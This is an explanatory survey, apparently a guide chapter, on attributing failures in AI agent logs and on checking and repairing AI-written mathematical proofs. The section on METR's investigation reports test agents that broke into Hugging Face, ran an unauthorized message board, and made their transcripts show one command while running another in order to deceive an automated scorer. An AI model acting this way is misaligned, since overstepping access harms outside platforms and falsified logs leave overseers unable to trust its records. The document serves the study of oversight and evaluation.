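*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows how conspicuous planted errors can be. Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that classifies each step using only that step's words. On two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, it found the planted error in 95% and 100% of runs. In another collection, which also contains natural failures, it found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Scores on natural failures are therefore more useful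 than scores on planted errors for choosing an AI tool to read logs.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a broader task, which is to find and classify every error in a log. The dataset has 148 logs containing 841 errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model at the time, correctly located and classified 11% of the errors overall, with 18% in logs of information searches and 5% in logs of software repairs. The software logs averaged more than 600,000 tokens, too long for three of the eight models to process. The human annotators spent 30 to 40 minutes on each log, so they can't have read everything closely and probably missed some errors.

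Most mistakes in an agent's log may not make its run fail. *VERSE* (2026) planted 3,868 single faults in successful runs, and only about 36% of them caused a failure. An AI supervisor then read 1,354 of the failed runs. Its first guess about which part of the agent's software contained the fault was right 62.0% of the time, but it was far less reliable at finding the faulty step.

### Testing a diagnosis by running the agent again

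Calling a step decisive is a claim about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The direct way to test that claim is to restore the situation before the step and let the agent continue from there.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, did this with coding agents. Let V(t) be the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the end of step t. A failed run starts at the agent's usual success rate for the task and ends at 0. The loss at step t is

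V(t − 1) − V(t),

and the losses add up to the starting value. If V goes from 0.6 to 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0 over four steps, step 3 accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6, or two thirds of the loss.

The researchers estimated V for 47 failed runs by restarting the agent an average of 331 times per run. They also asked four AI judges to mark the first mistake in each run. The judges picked the step with the largest loss in only 7 of their 188 answers. Of the 95 marked steps that the researchers tested, 64 showed no loss and only 4 showed a loss of 0.2 or more. A human annotator did little better, as 5 of the 10 tested steps that the annotator had marked showed no loss.

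These estimates are rough because, with 16 restarts before and after a step, the standard error of the loss can be as high as 0.18. Some of the 64 steps may therefore have done a little damage. The small number of large losses is stronger evidence that the judges rarely found the point where the run went wrong.

The measure can also miss mistakes that are decisive in the usual sense, because a drop in V shows where an agent did worse than it usually does. Suppose an agent misreads a certain file nine times out of ten. Its chance of success is already low before it opens the file, so V can't fall much when it misreads the file, even though correcting the mistake could save the run.

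Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test the correction itself, on agents that failed the same task repeatedly. The agents worked in a simulated back office of an online shop, where they had to handle refunds, recalls and damaged goods. The test has four stages:

1. A model reads the log of a failed run, picks a step and proposes one action to replace it.
2. A program restores the exact state before that step and carries out the new action.
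3. The original agent continues from there, five times.
4. As a placebo, the program does the same with the agent's original action.

The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the placebo. On 62 failures, the best of 13 models, Grok 4.7, scored 51.3 points, though the differences between models could be due to chance. For 5 of the failures, no model found a repair. A successful repair doesn't have to be at the original mistake, because a later action that finds the right information can also make the run succeed.

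Some models were better at repairing a failed run afterwards than at intervening during it. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at repairing runs it knew had failed. When it watched the same runs unfold without knowing the outcome and could replace one action, it scored 14.5 points lower and came last of the five models tested.

Few real tasks are this easy to run again. An agent can't unsend an email, and web pages change. The model may also behave differently the second time. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that rounding and the way a provider groups requests can change the output of models on its servers, even at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove randomness. A model that ran alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed replayed exactly. Shen and colleagues kept their agents off the network but could still reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs, because the others printed values that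 changed each time. Several hundred restarts are also a lot for one diagnosis.

Partial replay takes less compute. Shen and colleagues first tested widely spaced steps, then halved the intervals where V had fallen sharply. A developer who already suspects a step can restart the agent just before and just after it, in a copy of the environment that sends no real emails or payments. Twenty restarts from each point would be enough to detect a fall from 60% to 10%, but not one from 60% to 50%.

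This works best when a single step caused most of the failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) found that only one to three steps decided the outcome in many failed runs. But in the coding runs, about two thirds of the judges' labels were on runs where no single step accounted for half the loss. Looking for one decisive mistake in such a run is misleading.

### Outsiders reading a thousand traces

Sometimes investigators cannot rerun a model. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then deactivated the main model involved and closed it to research, so outside investigators had to rely on the records. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what the investigators could learn from the records in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

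Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw traces that outsiders normally can't see, and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, and OpenAI chose which dates they could examine and was allowed to remove non-public information from their report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it.

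OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it found by searching for signs of the break-in. A sample chosen this way can't show how many agents stayed out of the attack. OpenAI later added 1,196 transcripts (some already in the first set) by searching for any use of the message board. To see how complete the collection was, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript in which an agent wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in the collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Other reviewers can run the same check if they have a second record to compare with the traces they were given.

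METR concluded from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to learn how the test would score them.

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. They wrote over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent missed a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's malicious code submission without making clear that the submission was deceptive. Roughly 5% of the agents involved in the attack were also based on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR couldn't rule out that the model had lied in its analysis.

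Some agents found a way to make their transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one test, the recorded command should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". METR found such substitutions in at least 96 transcripts. All were small and obvious, but a careful one would be much harder to notice. Before relying on a log, a reviewer should therefore ask whether the agent could have altered it.

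METR didn't know why many of the agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July, and couldn't rule out that some had edited their logs afterwards. The agreed scope did not cover how training had produced the behaviour. Whenever the agents in METR's examples gave a reason for tampering with their transcripts, it was to deceive the automated scorer, never people. Because a trace may not be faithful, this is better evidence of what the agents wrote than of whether they had other motives.

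## Repairing an error and deciding whether to accept the result

A checker can rewrite a bad step in an argument and see whether the rest still holds, whereas an agent can't take back a refund it gave to the wrong customer. But not every error needs repair, and some arguments can't be repaired.

### Four questions about an error

The reader should first confirm that the error is real. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge reported 29 errors in AI-written proofs, and two experts overturned three of them. The judge had compared the proofs with a longer human-written proof and marked a case as missing, although the statement to be proved didn't require it.

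If the error is real, four questions help to decide what to do:

1. *Does the conclusion depend on the step?* If not, delete the step and leave the rest alone.
2. *Is the conclusion still plausible?* Try the quick tests again, such as small cases. If the conclusion is false, no repair can save the argument.
3. *Can known facts or methods replace the step?* If so, write out the replacement in full.
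4. *What needs checking again?* This includes the new step and every later step that used the old one. If the repair changed the conclusion, check that it still answers the question.

Take the trace about friends, whose last step applied the pigeonhole principle to n people and n possible values. The conclusion depends directly on that step, and it holds for every small group, so a repair is worth trying. The principle needs fewer values than people, and the condition that friendship is mutual, which the trace never used, may supply the missing step. The repaired trace is:

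1. Each person has between 0 and n − 1 friends in the group.
2. If someone has n − 1 friends, that person is friends with everyone else. Because friendship is mutual, everyone else has at least one friend, so nobody has 0.
3. The values 0 and n − 1 therefore can't both occur, which leaves at most n − 1 different values in use.
4. There are n people, so by the pigeonhole principle two of them share a value.

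Step 2 also needs n to be at least 2, because the only person in a group of one has n − 1 = 0 friends.

Replacing friendship with liking exposed the original flaw, and the same replacement can also check the repair. The new trace then fails at step 2, as it should, because liking need not be mutual. If Cem likes both Ana and Ben, Ana may still like nobody.

Some repairs change the claim, for example by adding a condition. *ProofLoom* (2026), a paper on formalizing optimization research, gives a corrected result the top mark only if it includes five things: the original claim, what was wrong with it, the corrected claim, how the two are related, and a complete proof. Without the first four, a reader may not notice that the new proof is for a different claim.

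Rechecking is easier if someone has recorded which results depend on which. *KAPPA*, the system that checks statistics papers with Lean and AI agents, found a lemma whose proof used an assumption missing from the lemma's statement. It marked two theorems and another lemma as verified only on the condition that part of the faulty lemma held. Once the faulty lemma had passed a new audit, the system could remove that condition from the other lemma.

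### Whether AI models can repair their own traces

In 2024, Tyen and colleagues found that language models were bad at locating errors in their own reasoning but could correct them when told where they were. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) considers the models' success at correction unsurprising, because continuing from a correct beginning takes the same ability as writing a solution from scratch.

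Samanta and colleagues asked whether models would locate errors better in a trace with clear steps. Their method works like this:

1. The model writes its solution one step at a time. Each step makes a single observation, calculation or deduction.
2. A check decides whether the final answer is right. In the main experiment, the check used the known answer.
3. If the answer is wrong, the model names the first step that it can't justify from the question and the earlier steps. Its instructions are not to solve the problem again.
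4. A program deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there. The cycle repeats up to a set limit.

The researchers tested eight open-weight models on questions in mathematics, science and common sense. The method produced what they call a self-correction lift of 15% to 31%. For comparison, they joined the same steps into continuous text and had the model quote the faulty passage. This made correction less effective, which suggests that clear steps help models find their own errors as well as helping human readers.

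The improvement overstates how well models repair reasoning. Some questions were multiple-choice, so a model that keeps trying until the check passes may reach the right option by chance. The comparison with continuous text is better evidence, because both versions had this advantage. A correct final answer also doesn't show that the new steps are sound. When the models had to judge their own answers, the method matched or outperformed methods that rewrite the whole response.

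Newer systems have repaired harder material. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), AI provers working on collections of programming tasks found 23 faulty entries. The specification had the wrong logic in nine of them and lacked a necessary condition in five. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then proposed fixes for all 23, and the best prover proved 20 of the corrected statements. A person still has to judge whether those statements match what the tasks' authors meant.

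*KAPPA* was tested on three statistics papers with known errors. It found all the errors and raised no false alarms. Each report ended with a repair close to the one the papers' authors had published, and one repair was simpler than theirs. Three papers are too few to estimate its success rate, but they show that a model can sometimes repair errors in published research, not only in textbook exercises.

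### What expert referees decided in First Proof

The First Proof project provides some of the best evidence on how often experts accept AI proofs. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe a test of four AI systems on ten problems from mathematicians' unpublished research. Each solution went to two or three expert referees, who didn't know which system had written it. The editors then gave it one of four verdicts:

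| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Princeton Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Total | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because a technical fault kept it from submitting one solution. Technical faults also disrupted the Momus run. Overall, 17 of the 39 solutions passed with at most minor revisions.

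The editors gave referees a useful test for separating minor revisions from major ones. A revision was minor if the referee would trust a mathematician in the field to fix the error without anyone reviewing the correction. However, many solutions with minor revisions needed better citations or explanations but no mathematical repair. Three of them closely followed a published paper by Richard Schwartz, who had contributed the problem, and two of those didn't cite it.

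The rejected solutions failed in several ways:

- *A missing key step.* One solution spent a long time on easy material, then said that the crucial claim followed from standard arguments, which were not sufficient.
- *A citation that doesn't support the claim.* ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attributed to an earlier paper a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove. The paper contains no such theorem.
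- *A false lemma.* Referees found an explicit counterexample to a lemma on which one proof depended.
- *A small change in wording that hides the difficulty.* One proof cited a result as true everywhere when it holds only *almost everywhere*, which allows exceptions on a negligible set. The referees thought a non-expert would struggle to find this error.
- *The wrong target.* Two solutions tried to prove false statements, and another proved a weaker theorem than the one set.

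The referees often found that routine parts were meticulous while the hardest steps got little attention. A reader should therefore read the most difficult part first. If that part relies on a citation, they should open the source and look for the exact result.

Repairing a solution can take a lot of work. For one of the three solutions that needed major revisions, a referee thought that the approach was correct but that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix everything.

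It can be hard to judge the size of a repair before attempting it. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one model writes a proof and another, the critic, checks it for errors. On one problem, the critic accepted a proof that the referees later rejected because one claim was unproved. When the researchers gave GPT-5.5 Pro the same proof, it partly identified the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It changed its recommendation to major revisions after seeing the human solution, which showed how much was missing.

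Critics that have followed a proof through many drafts may also become too lenient. On another problem, a critic that remembered the earlier drafts accepted seven versions that a new critic rejected. The referees agreed that this proof needed major revisions. New critics aren't always right, but it makes sense to give a repaired proof to a reader who hasn't seen the earlier versions.

Schmitt and colleagues also tried ProofCouncil on 30 open problems from mathematicians and received reviews of 21 results:

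| Reviewer's judgement | Results |
|---|---|
| Complete solution | 5 |
| Promising, but not fully verified | 2 |
| Useful partial progress | 8 |
| No apparent error, but little progress | 4 |
| Solution to an easier version of the problem | 2 |

No reviewer found a false proof among the results that claimed to solve the problem. Misreading the question was a bigger danger, and the critic was unlikely to notice a misreading because it shared the writer's interpretation. Several mathematicians complained that the proofs were dense and would need expanding before people outside the subfield could read them. Dense proofs are harder to check, and they are also harder to repair because a reader who finds a gap has less explanation of what the writer intended.

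Accuracy has since improved more than readability. First Proof (2026) reports that on a third batch of ten problems in October, ProofCouncil with newer models solved nine, GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, and the one system built on an open-weight model made major errors in every solution. But referees gave about a third of ProofCouncil's solutions a negative average score for exposition.

The third batch also gave negative marks for wrong answers, to discourage doubtful submissions. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system left some problems unanswered, which saves reviewers the work of finding the gap in a failed attempt.

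### Errors in human papers

Recent AI checks have shown that human mathematicians also publish mistakes. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, one of ProofCouncil's developers, reports a large check in which GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from arXiv papers and searched for counterexamples.

| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August to September 2026 |
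|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Wording with a gap, but a clear intention | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error, where a central claim needs reworking | 5.9% | 1.5% |

In the earlier papers, minor errors were about five times as common as major ones. The fall in major errors is based on few papers. The last figure is two, while the earlier rate would have given about eight. Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and corrected what it found. Models may also be worse at detecting errors in partly AI-written work, which would make the later papers look better than they are.

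These percentages don't show whether people make fewer mistakes than AI systems do. A search for counterexamples finds false theorems but misses bad proofs of true theorems, such as the one in the original friends trace. First Proof's referees judged the proofs themselves. The AI systems in First Proof also had 24 hours to attempt problems chosen for them, whereas mathematicians choose their own problems and decide when to publish.

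*Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported mistakes in five, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five. In one, which Castillo-Ramirez had co-written, the proof of a theorem misdescribed some of the objects involved, but the theorem still seems to hold with the correct description. Some of the other reports were counterexamples to theorems as stated, so a better proof couldn't fix those theorems.

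According to Castillo-Ramirez, confirming a reported error often takes minutes, while certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. But nobody knows how many errors the AI missed in the other papers.

Peer review and publication don't guarantee repair either. Zheng (2026), in *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, examined the computer calculations behind a published theorem and found 11 defects that affected the proof. The defects don't show that the theorem is false, but they mean the published calculations don't prove it. The journal version corrected none of the defects in the earlier online version.

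### Why mathematicians accept proofs that need repair

One might expect mathematicians to withhold acceptance until somebody has fixed every serious error. D’Alessandro argues that they don't, and that Easwaran is therefore wrong to require an acceptable proof to be transferable. The argument runs as follows:

1. Mathematicians accept some proofs that are broken but fixable.
2. A broken proof isn't transferable, because experts have to find and fix a serious error themselves before it can convince them.
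3. So mathematicians accept some proofs that aren't transferable.

D’Alessandro proposes a weaker requirement, that the proof be *corrigible*. A corrigible argument is correct in outline and fixable where it is broken.

One example is Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about which three-dimensional spaces are equivalent to a sphere. His papers contained gaps and some incorrect statements. Over the following years, several groups worked through the papers and found no serious problem that his methods couldn't fix. Mathematicians credit Perelman with the proof, although other people wrote out the full argument.

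The other example is Camille Jordan's proof that a closed curve which doesn't cross itself divides the plane into exactly two parts. For some time, mathematicians thought the proof was hopeless, and the first widely accepted proof, by Oswald Veblen, used different methods. Later readers decided that Jordan's idea was right and the proof's flaws were minor. Thomas Hales published a modernised version that keeps all the major ideas.

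Perelman's case supports the argument better than Jordan's. Mathematicians at first rejected Jordan's proof and later came to value it, so his case mainly shows that experts can misjudge whether a proof is fixable.

D'Alessandro also points to how journals referee papers. In one survey, about half of the editors said that referees should check some arguments in detail but not necessarily all. In interviews with seven mathematicians, Line Andersen found that referees usually compare the outline with what they already know, then read the surprising or suspicious parts line by line.

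A defender of transferability could reply that an error is no worse than a gap, since experts routinely fill gaps in proofs. D'Alessandro answers that an expert can usually see what belongs in an acceptable gap. To repair a serious error, the reader first has to notice it and then look for a fix that may not exist. A proof may be beyond repair even if another proof shows that the theorem is true.

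The reply seems right, and mathematicians accept some proofs before all the repairs are complete. But they accept these proofs from each other, and it doesn't follow that a reader should treat AI traces the same way.

### Whether the same tolerance suits AI traces

Many AI traces have only one reader, the person who asked the question, whereas Perelman's proof had readers willing to spend years on it. Famous results still attract attention. Four days after OpenAI's October release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counted 14 proofs that had needed repairs and another three that had been withdrawn. It described such repairs as normal for new mathematics. But experts can't read every such proof closely at that speed. First Proof needed about 30 referees for only 39 solutions.

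Even experts can struggle to check an AI solution. In First Proof's informal first batch, the organisers found some nearly impossible to check, according to Harvard FAS.

Human authors can also vouch for a proof and answer questions about it, whereas nobody has taken on this responsibility for a trace straight from a model. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) shows how this can work for AI-generated mathematics. Its human author directed AI systems through about three days of searching for a proof and about another day of repairs and checks. They removed some overly strong claims after finding counterexamples. The author treated agreement between AI systems as a reason for further checking, and the paper doesn't cite any AI as an authority. It also states that its automated checks and AI audits don't replace a human audit.

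Referees' usual shortcut, comparing a proof's outline with what an expert knows, may also work less well on AI proofs. It is useful if proofs that look careful are usually careful in the steps that matter. First Proof's referees often found AI proofs that gave routine steps in detail but left out the difficult one. Unsupported citations also make the outline look stronger. These reports don't measure how much less reliable the shortcut is, but they are a reason not to accept an AI proof on its outline alone.

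AI has made some repairs much faster. Completing Perelman's argument took years of expert work, so waiting for every repair would have delayed recognition of a correct result. A model can often attempt a repair in minutes or hours, so someone who thinks an AI trace is fixable can ask for the repaired version and check it before relying on the argument. The prospect of a repair is therefore usually a poor reason to accept an AI trace as it stands, though it is a good reason to keep working on it.

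If the first repair fails, the reader can try again, but repeated failures suggest that the argument may not be fixable. ProofCouncil often got stuck trying to fix one issue without getting closer to a complete proof.

Later work by other people can justify accepting parts of a result. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, found that others had independently reused the method behind one of OpenAI's August results. Later work also supported the disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, but nobody had independently reproduced OpenAI's stronger claim about an infinite family of examples. A reader could reasonably be more confident that the conjecture is false than that the stronger claim is true.

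### When to accept, repair or reject

How much work a trace deserves depends on the harm that a wrong result would do. Let p be the chance that the result is wrong, c the share of wrong results that a further check would catch, and L the loss from relying on a wrong one. Ignoring false alarms, the check is worth paying for if it costs less than

p × c × L.

If there is a 10% chance of a mistake that would cost 2,000 euros, and a check catches 70% of such mistakes, the check is worth up to 0.1 × 0.7 × 2,000 = 140 euros. If the mistake would cost only 20 euros, the same check is worth up to 1.40 euros.

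A similar estimate helps to decide between repairing a trace and starting again. Suppose a repair attempt takes one hour and works 30% of the time. A working repair then takes an average of 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3 hours. If a new solution takes two hours and works 80% of the time, the average is 2/0.8 = 2.5 hours, so starting again is better. Both figures assume that the chance of success stays the same from one attempt to the next. But each failed repair is a reason to think the next is less likely to work, so it helps to set a limit on repairs in advance.

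The table combines the state of the argument with the stakes:

| What the reader has found | A mistake would do little harm and is easy to undo | Others will build on the result, or a mistake can't be undone |
|---|---|---|
| The conclusion doesn't depend on the error | Accept the result | Delete the error and have someone else confirm that nothing needs it, then accept if the rest has passed its checks |
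| A short repair by known methods is available | Repair the step, check what depends on it, and accept | Write out the repair, and accept only after a new reader has checked it and everything that depends on it |
| The outline looks right, but the repair needs substantial work | Use the conclusion provisionally if it passes independent tests | Treat the conclusion as unproved until someone completes and checks the repair |
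| The conclusion is false, or repeated repairs have failed | Reject the argument and start again if the question still matters | Reject the argument and warn anyone who has already used it |

A student who only wants to know whether the claim about friends is true could accept it without repairing the trace, because the claim passes every test on small groups. A teacher who wants to use the trace in a lesson should insist on the repaired version.

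Some readers won't know enough to tell a short repair from one that needs substantial work. For a low-stakes question, they can still test the conclusion independently. When the stakes are high, they should not rely on the result until they have an expert's judgment or a machine-checked proof.
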